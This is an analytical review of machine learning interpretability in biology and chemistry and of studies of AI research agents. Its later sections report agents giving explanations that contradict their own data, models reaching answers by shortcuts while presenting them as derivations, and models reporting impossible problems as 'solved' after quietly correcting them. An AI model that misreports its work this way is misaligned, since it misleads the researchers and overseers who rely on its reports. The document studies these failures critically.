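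The new people were 25 participants in OPTIMA, the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing. They differed from the first group mainly in their age, in the method of diagnosis and in any effects of how staff had collected and sequenced the samples. The classifier was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the eleven measures into a probability. For comparison, the researchers put two other kinds of measure through the same selection: methylation, and estimates of which cell types the fragments came from. These are the results for the 25 people:

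| Measures | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

### What a test on 25 people can establish

If 13 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, there are 13 × 12 = 156 pairs of a patient and a healthy person, and an AUROC of 0.78 means that the classifier ranked the patient higher in about 122 of them. Each patient appears in 12 pairs, so moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the score by about 0.08. The interval from 0.56 to 0.95 is the range of true scores reasonably compatible with the result, so the marker could be anything from barely better than guessing to excellent.

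The interval excludes 0.5, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. With 13 patients and 12 healthy people, a classifier that guesses at random would score 0.78 or more about 1% of the time. Goodfire tested three kinds of measure separately, but the chance that at least one of three such classifiers would score this well is still only about 3%.

The evidence that fragment length is better than methylation is much weaker. Fragment length scored 0.23 higher, but if the two errors are independent, the published intervals imply that the true gap could be anywhere from roughly −0.09 to 0.55. Methylation could therefore be as good as fragment length, or slightly better. Both classifiers ranked the same 25 people, so their errors may be related, and a person-by-person comparison might narrow this range.

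Goodfire nevertheless concludes that fragment length generalises better than the types of marker others had reported. It built the methylation classifier itself, so the classifier's score of 0.55 does not apply to any test that other groups have published. The benefit of combining measures is even less certain. The rise from 0.78 to 0.84 comes from getting about nine more pairs right, fewer than the 12 pairs that include any one patient. By a standard approximation, measuring a score of 0.78 to within 0.05 either way would take about 330 people, half of them patients.

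The researchers also tried their final classifier on people with and without Parkinson's disease. It scored 0.51, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.62, which Goodfire takes as a sign that the marker might distinguish the two diseases. The result is also some evidence that the classifier was not merely detecting a difference in how clinics handle patients' and volunteers' blood, since it might then have picked out the Parkinson's patients too. This holds only if the Parkinson's study had the same difference in handling.

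### How blood handling changes fragment length

Goodfire's method can identify which features drive a model's predictions, but Goodfire says its main limitation is that it cannot show whether those features reflect the disease or an artefact of data collection. For example, fragment length may track real pathology or vary with a confounder.

Confounders are a particular concern here because almost every stage of preparing a blood sample can affect the measured fragment lengths. Liu and colleagues explain that DNA from white blood cells builds up when blood stands in ordinary EDTA tubes. Tubes with a stabilising agent reduce this. Storage temperature, transport and repeated freezing and thawing also matter, although the evidence on freezing is mixed. Common sequencing methods are also biased towards fragments of 100 to 500 letters, and they miss populations of fragments that methods designed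 for single-stranded or very long DNA can detect.

Suppose that 15% of everyone's DNA fragments are shorter than 147 letters. A clinic processes its patients' blood at once, but the healthy volunteers' blood sits in tubes until white blood cells have contributed a fifth of the DNA, all of it in longer fragments. The share of short fragments in the volunteers' samples drops to 12%. The patients then seem to have unusually many short fragments, even though the disease hasn't changed their share. A classifier could use this difference to identify patients, much as the X-ray networks used signs of the hospital.

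Ranking the regions within each person protects against the simplest version of this problem, because the ranks stay the same if the share falls from 15% to 12% everywhere. The protection fails if the extra DNA affects some regions more than others, which is plausible because Prima Mente chose regions where cell types differ. Testing on a second group helps only if that group's blood was handled differently.

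A real example comes from an earlier Alzheimer's study, *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* (Macías, Alba-Linares and colleagues, 2025), which measured methylation in the cell-free DNA of 35 patients and 35 healthy people. About half of the samples also contained stray DNA outside the expected size range. The researchers put its presence at 42% in the healthy group and 55% in the patients, a difference just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). Samples with more stray DNA tended to have higher methylation readings (correlation 0.445), so the researchers had to correct all their later analyses for stray DNA.

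A laboratory could test the eleven measures directly by splitting each blood sample, processing one half immediately and the other half a day later, and checking whether the measures change. It could also have the same staff collect blood from patients and healthy people in the same clinics, then send part of each sample to a second sequencing centre.

Even a real biological difference might not be specific to Alzheimer's. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, a summary of data from 1,446 people, reports that fragment sizes change with age and fragmentation patterns change in vascular, neurological and inflammatory diseases. Adleff, Annapragada and colleagues (2026), in *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases*, found changes across many illnesses in 1,576 people. In liver disease, some of the changes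 came from the immune system rather than the liver. Prima Mente's training group was well matched for age and sex, which makes age a less likely explanation. But doctors usually need to distinguish Alzheimer's from other causes of memory loss in older people who may have several illnesses, which is harder than distinguishing patients from healthy people.

### Earlier evidence, later validation and commercial interest

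Goodfire calls fragment length a novel class of marker for Alzheimer's and says nobody had applied it systematically to the disease. The earlier evidence is mixed. Macías and colleagues found a median length of 167 letters in patients and 165 in healthy people, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.45). This doesn't contradict Goodfire's result, because the median over all fragments can stay the same while lengths in individual regions change. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research*, a 2025 review, mentions a comparison in which patients and healthy people had similar amounts of cell-free DNA but notably different fragmentation. The summary of the data from 1,446 people reports that fragmentation patterns detected Alzheimer's among 645 of them, but doesn't give the accuracy.

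These reports make it more plausible that Alzheimer's affects fragmentation. They also show that researchers could arrive at the idea without Pleiades, particularly since cancer researchers had used short fragments for years. Goodfire itself describes the contribution more modestly than "novel class" suggests, presenting the analysis of the model as a way to decide which of many possible signals to investigate first.

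None of these other studies tested Goodfire's eleven measures. In January 2026 Goodfire said validation in larger groups was under way, and on its customer page it promises a publication, but no results seem to have been published by December 2026. Prima Mente has reported results for the complete Pleiades system. According to the biotechnology news outlet GEN, a study at 15 British sites is using the system, which had an 89% success rate at detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, or 97% when combined with protein markers. These success rates aren't a test of the fragment-length marker, because the complete system can also use methylation.

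The company's 2025 preprint, *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, presents detecting Alzheimer's and Parkinson's as a main result. The abstract of a 2026 conference paper on the same model, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, mentions neither disease. A new blood test for Alzheimer's would also have competition. American regulators had cleared four by August 2026, according to Psychiatric News' *FDA Clears Two New Blood Tests to Detect Alzheimer's in Adults* (2026).

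Both companies stand to gain from a positive result. Prima Mente wants regulatory approval for diagnostic tests, and Goodfire sells the software and expertise used in the analysis and presents the study as a customer success. Employees of the two companies did the work together, and outsiders can't repeat the whole analysis because Pleiades's training data are proprietary. They could still test the marker, which requires only sequenced blood samples and a list of eleven measures.

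### BPNet and edited DNA

Five years earlier, Žiga Avsec and colleagues had tested an explanation of a network in living cells. They studied transcription factors, proteins that help switch genes on and off by attaching to short DNA sequences called motifs. Biologists knew many of the motifs, but not how their arrangement affects binding. The team's network, BPNet, published in 2021, predicts from a DNA sequence how strongly four of these proteins will bind at each letter in mouse embryonic stem cells.

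The training data came from ChIP-nexus, in which an enzyme trims the DNA back to the edge of the attached protein and leaves a sharp footprint. After training the network, the researchers calculated an attribution score for every letter and grouped the high-scoring stretches that recurred across the genome into motifs. They then used the network in place of an experiment, placing pairs of motifs at different distances in artificial sequences and recording how the predicted binding changed.

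The model predicted that a motif for the protein Sox2 would increase nearby binding of the protein Nanog, while a Nanog motif would have much less effect on Sox2 binding. The researchers tested this by using CRISPR gene editing to change letters of these motifs in the cells' own DNA, then measuring binding again. Damaging a Sox2 motif weakened Nanog's binding nearby, but damaging a Nanog motif had little effect on Sox2 binding.

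The experiment could distinguish between competing explanations. If the two proteins merely tended to bind in the same stretches of DNA, damaging one motif should not have affected the other protein. If they helped each other equally, damaging either motif should have affected the other protein. The result therefore confirmed both the network's prediction and the explanation the researchers had drawn from it, that Sox2's motif helps Nanog bind. It did not show how this happens physically, and the edits covered only a tiny fraction of the places where the rule should apply.

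The test also avoided many of the difficulties of interpreting features inside a network, because the explanation described how BPNet's output changes when its input changes. The researchers could observe this directly and use gene editing to make the same change to a cell's DNA. Pleiades cannot be tested with an equally simple experiment, because nobody can shorten the fragments in a person's blood to see whether Alzheimer's develops.

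### A structural class of antibiotics

In 2023, Felix Wong and colleagues at MIT and the Broad Institute used explanations to look for antibiotics. They tested whether 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, trained graph neural networks on the results, and used the networks to predict the activity of 12,076,365 other molecules. They also predicted which molecules would be toxic to human cells and excluded those.

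For promising molecules, the researchers looked for a "rationale", a part of the molecule with high predicted activity by itself. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a review, identifies the method as Monte Carlo tree search. The search starts from the whole molecule and tries removing different pieces, and the network scores what remains after each removal. It more often follows removals that have kept the score high so far, and ends with a small substructure. When many promising molecules share a substructure, they form a candidate class.

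The researchers then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Those that worked against *S. aureus* were more likely to belong to the classes suggested by the rationales. One class was effective against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria, including MRSA, and the bacteria did not readily become resistant to it. In mice, it reduced the number of bacteria in MRSA infections of the skin and thigh.

These experiments clearly confirmed the network's predictions that particular compounds would work. They partly supported the explanations, because a rationale that helps find active compounds is useful to a chemist. But a substructure can mark active molecules without being the part that acts on the bacteria. A more direct test would compare close copies of an active molecule, some with a small change inside the substructure and others with an equally small change elsewhere. If the rationale is right,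 changes inside the substructure should usually reduce activity more.

The rationales also could not explain how the compounds kill bacteria, because the networks had learned only whether growth stopped. Researchers had to investigate that separately in the laboratory. The Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates* quotes one of the researchers as saying that the molecules attack bacterial cell membranes without substantially damaging human ones.

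A prediction can succeed without any explanation. Stokes and colleagues had earlier found the antibiotic halicin with a deep-learning model that gave no reasons for its choice. According to the review, halicin has little structural similarity to known antibiotics, with a score of about 0.21, where 1 is a perfect match. A rationale gives chemists a substructure they can vary to make related compounds. After the 2023 study, the researchers passed their findings to Phare Bio, a nonprofit that planned to analyse the compounds' chemistry and possible clinical use. The Broad Institute says the laboratory also began designing new molecules from scratch with similar substructure-based methods.

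### Confirmed discoveries since 2025

Few discoveries seem to have started from a feature inside a network and then passed an experimental test. Goodfire described the Pleiades study in 2026 as an early example of turning a model's mechanisms into testable hypotheses, and the study's marker has not yet been confirmed. The new binding sites suggested by Simon and Zou's protein features also need laboratory tests. Methods like BPNet's, which start from attribution scores for the letters of a DNA sequence, have made more progress.

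*Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* (2025) applied BPNet to a signalling pathway in mouse trophoblast stem cells, which come from the part of the embryo that forms the placenta. The researchers mapped where five proteins bind to DNA. Binding was most closely correlated between YAP1 and TEAD4, the two proteins that carry the pathway's signal, as expected, since YAP1 attaches to DNA through TEAD4. Explanations of the network's predictions also showed something the correlation could not, that motifs for a third protein, TFAP2C, strengthen the binding of the other two. The researchers then supported this finding with experiments.

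*Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* used two networks to study weak binding sites. These are hard to find because their sequences match a protein's preferred motif poorly, and many similar sequences occur in the genome by chance. One network learned to predict which stretches of DNA are open to proteins. The other, a BPNet model, learned from direct measurements of where five proteins bind. The researchers trained both on the same 154,827 regions, calculated attribution scores and compared the motifs each network found.

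If both networks mark the same weak site, the site is unlikely to be an artifact of one measurement. But the two models have similar designs, and the researchers interpreted them with the same attribution method, so some errors could appear in both. Editing a sample of the weak sites in living cells, as Avsec and colleagues did with the Sox2 and Nanog motifs, would test the explanations independently of either network.

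## AI research agents that reach correct results by faulty reasoning

An AI research agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it run code, simulations or laboratory instruments, read the results and decide what to do next. At the end, it writes a report that explains its results, whereas a network such as BPNet outputs numbers that researchers have to explain themselves. The agent's explanation may be wrong even when the result is correct. But the agent's data are also recorded, so anyone can check the explanation against the data without looking inside the model.

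### A simulated particle detector

*Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) made this comparison for a particle physics problem. Detectors buried in glacial ice record flashes from charged particles that cross the ice faster than light travels in it. A muon flies straight and gives off light at a fixed angle along its track. An electron almost immediately produces a compact shower of other particles, which gives off light in nearly all directions. The agents had to use a simulation of one detector to find out whether photon arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons.

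Eulig already knew an observable (a quantity calculated from the data) that does so, the early fraction:

*f* = photons arriving within about 1 nanosecond (ns) of the first / all photons in the event

Only a short stretch of a muon's track sends light straight to the detector, so this light all arrives at almost the same time, followed by a sparse tail of late photons. Light from an electron's shower arrives over about 10 ns. The fraction of light that arrives early is therefore higher for muons. This fraction is more reliable than the more obvious observable, σ, the standard deviation of the arrival times. σ is larger for muons when the particle passes 20 or 25 metres from the detector, but almost the same for both particles at 10 metres.

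Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem in 20 separate episodes, five for each of four sets of instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each had one episode per set. Eulig coded an episode as "correct answer, wrong mechanism" if it met two conditions. Rerunning the agent's method on its own data had to reproduce the claimed result at the distances it had offered as evidence. The agent's explanation also had to contradict those data, or claim to hold generally when only one or two distances supported it. These are the numbers of such episodes:

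| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | The two Gemini models |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| The question and five compulsory steps, including one to challenge the conclusions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| The formula for the early fraction and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| A partly false hint | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| **Total** | **4 of 20** | **3 of 8** |

The conference abstract gives the Gemini total as 4 of 8. The full paper counts the fourth episode as a plain failure, because the agent claimed to separate the particles almost completely at 10 metres but its own data gave an AUROC of only 0.56.

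The five compulsory steps seem to have helped Claude, but four of the five agents given them stopped using arrival times without offering a mechanism for what they used instead. The clearest contrast is between discovering the early fraction and using it, since none of the five Claude agents given only the question chose it, while all five given the formula reproduced the result and noticed that it became unreliable at 25 metres.

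### From data to a false claim

According to the hint in episode 19, electrons would have the higher early fraction. The agent calculated the opposite: 0.365 for muons against 0.170 for electrons at 10 metres, 0.365 against 0.200 at 20 metres, and 0.363 against 0.338 at 25 metres. It correctly rejected the hint, but then dismissed the early fraction because the direction of the difference was supposedly not robust, although muons had the higher value at all three distances.

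The agent chose σ instead. It said that the geometry of a muon's track spreads the arrival times over 10–15 ns. According to Eulig, this explanation predicts the clearest difference at 10 metres, but the agent's own table gave nearly equal values of σ at that distance, 6.73 ns for muons and 6.52 ns for electrons. The result was correct at 20 and 25 metres, where σ did separate the particles.

Eulig also counts the muons' 6.73 ns as contradicting the claimed 10–15 ns, but this is less convincing because photons spread evenly over 15 ns would have a σ of only about 4.3 ns. Data pooled across many episodes provide better evidence. When Eulig removed the latest 5% of photons from each event, the muons' average σ at 10 metres fell from 7.2 to 2.6 ns. Most of the width therefore came from a few late photons, not the geometry of the track.

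The three Claude agents that went wrong on the open question all made the same mistake of calculating the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each event's duration, instead of in the first nanosecond. Suppose an event's last photon arrives at 10 ns, so the first quarter of the event lasts 2.5 ns. One additional photon arriving at 100 ns would extend that quarter to 25 ns, and it would then contain all the photons but that one. At 10 metres, a typical electron event had 114 photons and a typical muon event 14, so electron events were more likely to include a late photon.

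The agents' version of the early fraction was therefore higher for electrons (0.92, against 0.69 for muons), and they explained that an electron's compact shower concentrates its light at the start. The same data contradict this explanation, because the share of photons in the first nanosecond was higher for muons (0.37, against 0.17 for electrons). All three agents said that their method worked less well at greater distances, but this caveat did not correct the error.

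Eulig coded every episode alone, and the classification of these three cases depends on how one reads the agents' reports. Electrons had a higher value of the quantity the agents had calculated, so the explanation is false only if it is read as a claim about when the light arrives, although one agent did write that electrons "concentrate photons in the leading edge". Eulig presents the episodes as evidence that such failures occur, not as an estimate of how often they occur.

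### Testing an agent where a standard observable fails

Eulig proposes that benchmarks include a setting where a standard observable is known to fail, and score whether the agent discovers the failure by itself. In this simulation, the benchmark could use σ at 10 metres.

A related check tests claims an agent has already made. A researcher turns the explanation into a prediction, such as "muons will have the larger σ", and tests it at a distance the agent did not use to justify the claim. This check flagged four of the seven false explanations. To flag the other three, Eulig had to recalculate the early fraction, which requires knowing the right observable in advance. Eulig designed both checks after coding the episodes, so flagging all seven does not show how well the checks would work on new episodes.

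The check also needs enough data. One of the four flags came from an agent that predicted a larger σ for muons, although its own run at 25 metres showed the reverse. Pooling the runs from all episodes restored the predicted order, so the reversal was a chance fluctuation. The agent was still partly at fault, because it saw the reversal, attributed it to scattering and continued to call σ robust. But the correct observable, the early fraction, could fail the check in the same way. With about four photons per event at 25 metres, it was not higher for muons in 11 of 26 runs, so a check based on one such run would have rejected the correct explanation about four times in ten.

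### More than 25,000 runs in eight domains

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied agents on a much larger scale. Some tasks, such as simulating molten glass or operating an atomic force microscope, had a well-defined procedure. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses. In one, the agent had to identify the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents, measuring acidity and performing flame tests, without using up a limited sample.

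The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of the runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and link the steps that depended on one another. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the sample contained 619 runs. On 25 of them, Claude's labels agreed with a human expert's about as often as two experts agreed with each other. The researchers then counted patterns in the linked steps:

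| Pattern | Share of annotated runs |
|---|---|
| The agent gathered a result and went on without using it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| It never updated a belief | 71% |
| It revised a belief because of contrary evidence | 26% |
| It tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes another project in which an agent went on to compare hypotheses even though its baseline had performed 95% below established results, which made any comparison meaningless.

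These percentages do not measure how often an agent was right for the wrong reason, because they cover unsuccessful runs as well as successful ones. An agent whose first hypothesis is correct may never meet contrary evidence, so the 26% does not imply that agents failed to revise a hypothesis when they should have in the other 74% of runs. Agents also left results unused more often in the procedural tasks (82%), where a result may only confirm that a step worked, than in the tasks that required hypotheses (60%). The more worrying finding is that the overall pattern of reasoning hardly changed with the kind of task, so the agents handled an unknown solution much as they handled a routine simulation.

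Ríos-García and colleagues also examined why some agents did better than others. They measured each model's reasoning ability in each domain with separate diagnostic questions, then fitted a statistical model of success on the main tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, and the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%. The software around the model, which formats its instructions and passes its requests to the tools, accounted for 1.5%. The researchers conclude that better software alone will not repair the reasoning. But they compared only two fairly simple kinds of software, while their three language models differed greatly in ability. The 1.5% figure is therefore weak evidence about more elaborate systems, such as teams of agents that criticise each other's work.

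Another experiment supports their conclusion more directly. The researchers had agents continue a task from partway through an earlier successful run. In procedural tasks, one or two steps from that run were enough to improve the success rate. In tasks that required hypotheses, the rate improved only when the agent received almost the entire run.

### How newer models compare

The agents in this study used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all from 2024 and 2025. By late 2026, developers had replaced all three with much stronger models, and the models Eulig tested were also out of date.

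In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 14 models, including several from the second half of 2026. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each consisting of a valid problem and a copy made impossible by changing one detail. For example, one problem describes a beam lying on a bed that can push up on it but not pull it down. The loads should lift the beam's left end by 3.49 millimetres, but in the impossible version a gauge shows that it has sunk by 2.84 millimetres. The instructions let the models answer "cannot solve" but did not warn them that a problem might be faulty.

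GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Skill at solving the problems does not fully explain the difference. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of a separate set of 25 valid problems and Opus 4.8 solved 19, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the impossible problems and Opus 4.8 only 7. Sonnet 5 rejected only 3, often because it made the right check but drew the wrong conclusion, as when it wrote that the gauge reading "directly confirms" that the beam had stayed down.

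Three recent models (Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5) failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. All 12 replies pointed out the flaw, but in 11 of them the model then solved a corrected version and reported the original as "solved". A person reading such a reply will probably see the warning, but a program that reads only the status will miss it. These results suggest that the best models now detect contradictory evidence far more reliably. They do not show that the models would do so in a long investigation, where the contradiction may be in a table the agent produced hours earlier.

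### Correct answers to exam questions by invalid methods

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for correct answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry questions that were reached by faulty methods. They call a solution "hacked" if it replaces the step the question is meant to test with a guess, a search or a remembered answer, and never independently establishes the result. A solution that uses a different method from the official one does not count as hacked if experts accept the method as legitimate.

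Specialists with doctorates labelled 300 solutions, one specialist per solution. The researchers used some of these labels to refine the instructions for a panel of three language models, which then judged thousands of solutions by majority vote. No model judged its own solutions. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at Olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts.

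Those rates are shares of all solutions, including ones with wrong answers. Among correct answers, the share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, a much weaker model. The overall rates also pool eleven models of very different ability. When only the strongest version from each family is counted, they fall to 16.1% at Olympiad level and 26.3% on Humanity's Last Exam.

Ren and colleagues describe all these figures as lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the solutions that the experts labelled as hacked. But the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions the experts accepted. With these error rates, it undercounts only when the true rate is above about 30%. A reported 37.4% would imply a true rate of about 46%, and a reported 28.3% would imply about 26%. The error rates evidently vary, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of easy solutions, well below 17%.

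In one of the paper's main examples, a question gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried the primes around it until one set of six gave the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as hacked because the model searched instead of deriving the answer from number theory. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so a matching product proves the answer. The method is a shortcut if the claim is that the model can do the intended number theory, but not if the claim is only that the answer is right.

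The typical chemistry case is more worrying for research. The model recalls a compound, checks that it fits some of the data and never rules out alternatives. On a new problem, the correct compound may not be in its memory, and the same procedure could lead it to a wrong compound that happens to fit.

The researchers also told three strong models not to use such shortcuts and let them decline to answer. With the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the questions. The share of solutions that were both correct and properly derived fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts, which the models usually could not replace with a valid derivation.

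Newer versions mostly used fewer shortcuts. On a shared set of questions, the shortcut rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% across three versions of GPT, and from 20.7% to 13.4% across three versions of Gemini. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% to 20.4% over three versions, then rose to 35.2% in Opus 4.8.

### Does the written reasoning reflect the computation?

All these studies judge reasoning by what a model writes, which may not be how it reached its answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which a model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get −827, and in the next step gives the correct answer, 73, which did not come from the written equation.

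Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes several experiments on language models, including reasoning models, which developers train to write intermediate steps before answering. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model performed no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps. In another study, 30% to 60% of the steps that openly available reasoning models wrote had little effect on their answers to math questions. Kambhampati suspects that the extra text helps a model retrieve a suitable answer, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory.

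Researchers at the leading companies doubt that such results apply to their newest systems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that one widely cited failure came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He also said that anyone can read the reasoning behind OpenAI's 2026 solution of a famous geometry problem. But OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of that reasoning. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't release the raw text from their reasoning models, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments on the strongest systems.

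The doubt affects some findings more than others. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50–69% of the correct answers from three small models. If the written reasoning did not produce the answers, its flaws don't show that the underlying computation was flawed. Ríos-García and colleagues face a similar problem, since an agent might take a result into account without writing that it had. Eulig's main finding is less affected, because a report that explains σ by the geometry of a muon's track is wrong about muons however the agent arrived at that explanation.

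Researchers have to examine a model's internal activity to find out what it computes. Buehler (2026), in *Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model*, did this with a version of Gemma 4, a language model whose weights Google has released, and distinguishes three kinds of evidence about mechanisms in materials science. Researchers can read individual concepts from the model's activity at a single point. They can find information about constitutive laws, which describe how a material responds to conditions such as load, in how the activity changes between carefully matched inputs. Finally, altering selected parts of the activity changes the model's answers to engineering questions.

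The alterations are evidence that Gemma uses some of this information, but not that its written explanations describe the same computation. Researchers could test this by altering the activity that represents one mechanism and checking whether the answer and the written explanation both change. If only the answer changed, the explanation would be a poor guide to how the model reached it.

### Human scientists also reason badly

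Human scientists have often reached true results by faulty reasoning. In 1824 Sadi Carnot found the correct limit on the efficiency of heat engines while wrongly treating heat as a fluid that engines do not use up. Miasma theory, which wrongly blamed disease on bad air, led to useful sanitary reforms. Scientists also resist contrary evidence. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Dan Shechtman, who met years of hostility after observing a supposedly impossible crystal pattern in 1982 and later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery.

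The 68% figure may not be peculiar to machines. Ríos-García and colleagues compared language models with one another but not with chemists doing the same tasks, and a chemist's notebook might also contain many unused results. Eulig did not give the detector problem to physics students either. Without such comparisons, the studies show that agents fall short of an ideal of scientific reasoning, but not whether they reason worse than people.

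Ríos-García and colleagues reply that peer review, replication and the risk to a scientist's reputation limit human error, while agents face no such constraints. This is only partly true, since a laboratory can send an agent's findings through the same review and replication. The practical difficulty is the time and work this takes. Bisht and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the study of 25,000 runs, point out that software can check a mathematical proof in seconds, whereas an attempt to make a new material can take months and its result still needs interpretation. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* is more optimistic about agents and praises recent models for exploring and revising before they commit to an answer, but it also identifies validation as the new bottleneck.

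Agents may also make less varied mistakes than people do. Science corrects itself partly because rival groups start from different assumptions and notice each other's errors. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two scientific fields and found that the models proposed similar ideas. In Eulig's study, three of five separate Claude agents defined the early fraction in the same wrong way. A laboratory that took their agreement as independent confirmation would have become more confident in a false explanation.

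## Whether scientists need to know why a model is right

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain and inflammation. They relied on it because they had seen it work in many patients. Some philosophers think a model can earn trust in a similar way, without anyone explaining it. Others think scientists who settle for unexplained predictions give up part of the purpose of science. The two sides are often thinking of different uses of models.

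### When an experiment justifies the result

The philosopher Eamon Duede argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) that scientists can make well-justified discoveries with models they don't understand. The argument depends on an old distinction between how someone arrives at an idea and what justifies believing it. If the model only supplies the idea, the justification has to come from somewhere else.

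In one of Duede's cases, mathematicians working with Google DeepMind trained a network to predict an algebraic property of a knot from its geometric measurements. They used attribution to estimate which measurements mattered most, combined the top three into a new quantity, and conjectured how it was related to the algebraic property. They then found counterexamples to this conjecture and proved a corrected version. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so nobody has to trust the network to accept the theorem.

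The same reasoning applies to halicin, an antibiotic that a model identified without an explanation. A compound that kills bacteria in a dish does so regardless of why chemists tried it. But an experiment justifies only the claim it tests. Suppose a library of 10,000 molecules contains 100 active ones, and a laboratory can test only 100 molecules. Choosing at random would find about one active molecule. If one in five of a model's suggestions were active, testing 100 of them would find 20, and the tests would confirm those 20 regardless of the rule the model had followed.

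But nobody would test the other 80 active molecules. If the model favours the style of well-known chemists, all 20 of its successes may be variants of familiar drugs, and the laboratory would have no sign of what the model had missed. Testing ten of the rejected molecules at random would not help much, because there is about a 90% chance that none of them would be active. Duede's argument therefore applies to the claim that a particular molecule works, but not that the model searched well.

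### Evidence that connects a model to its subject

Emily Sullivan, also a philosopher, argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than opacity. Sullivan compares a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions with one whose makers said it could infer people's sexual orientation from their faces. Dermatologists already had good evidence that melanomas look different from harmless moles. The makers of the second network had no comparable evidence for their biological explanation of its results, and differences in grooming or in how people photograph themselves could have produced the same results. The two networks may be equally opaque, but scientists can learn more from the first.

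The COVID-19 networks show a gap in this argument. Evidence that an image contains real signs of disease doesn't show that a given network uses them. Doctors had good evidence that COVID-19 changes how the lungs look, but a network trained on chest X-rays still relied partly on the letter marking the patient's left or right side.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart make a related objection in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022). They accept Sullivan's conclusion for a weak sense of understanding, but argue that scientists who want to explain a phenomenon with a network need to understand the network better than they now do. Sullivan's position could be extended to require evidence about the particular network, such as what happens when researchers swap the letters on two X-rays. This would answer the objection without requiring access to the network's internals. But anyone who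 extends the position this way accepts that scientists need to know what the network relies on, which is much of what people mean by explaining it.

### Building mechanisms in during training

Posner and colleagues think that explaining a finished model is the wrong place to start, because "interpretability research is about interpreting the model, not the world". If the model didn't learn nature's mechanism in training, as in the orbit experiments, no analysis of the model will find it. They use a flagpole to show how predicting differs from explaining. Given the angle of the Sun, anyone can calculate the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow, but the height explains the shadow's length, not the other way around. Training that rewards only prediction rewards both calculations equally.

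They propose "mechanistic world models", which would have three parts:

- variables, each with a learned type that plays a role like that of mass or position
- mechanisms, *m* = (Σ, *f*), where Σ lists the types of variable that go in and come out, and *f* calculates one from the other
- a structure, which assigns the variables of a particular system to the places in Σ

A gravity mechanism, for example, might take two masses and two positions and return a force. The model could use the same mechanism *f* for the Sun and Earth as for Jupiter and one of its moons, changing only the assignment of variables. Training would favour a small set of simple mechanisms that work in many systems. The model would also propose experiments for which rival explanations predict different results.

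Posner and colleagues present this as a conceptual blueprint. They acknowledge that existing methods for finding causal variables have succeeded mostly on synthetic data, and that methods for finding equations have mostly rediscovered known ones. They also leave open whether larger predictive models would develop the same abilities without special design.

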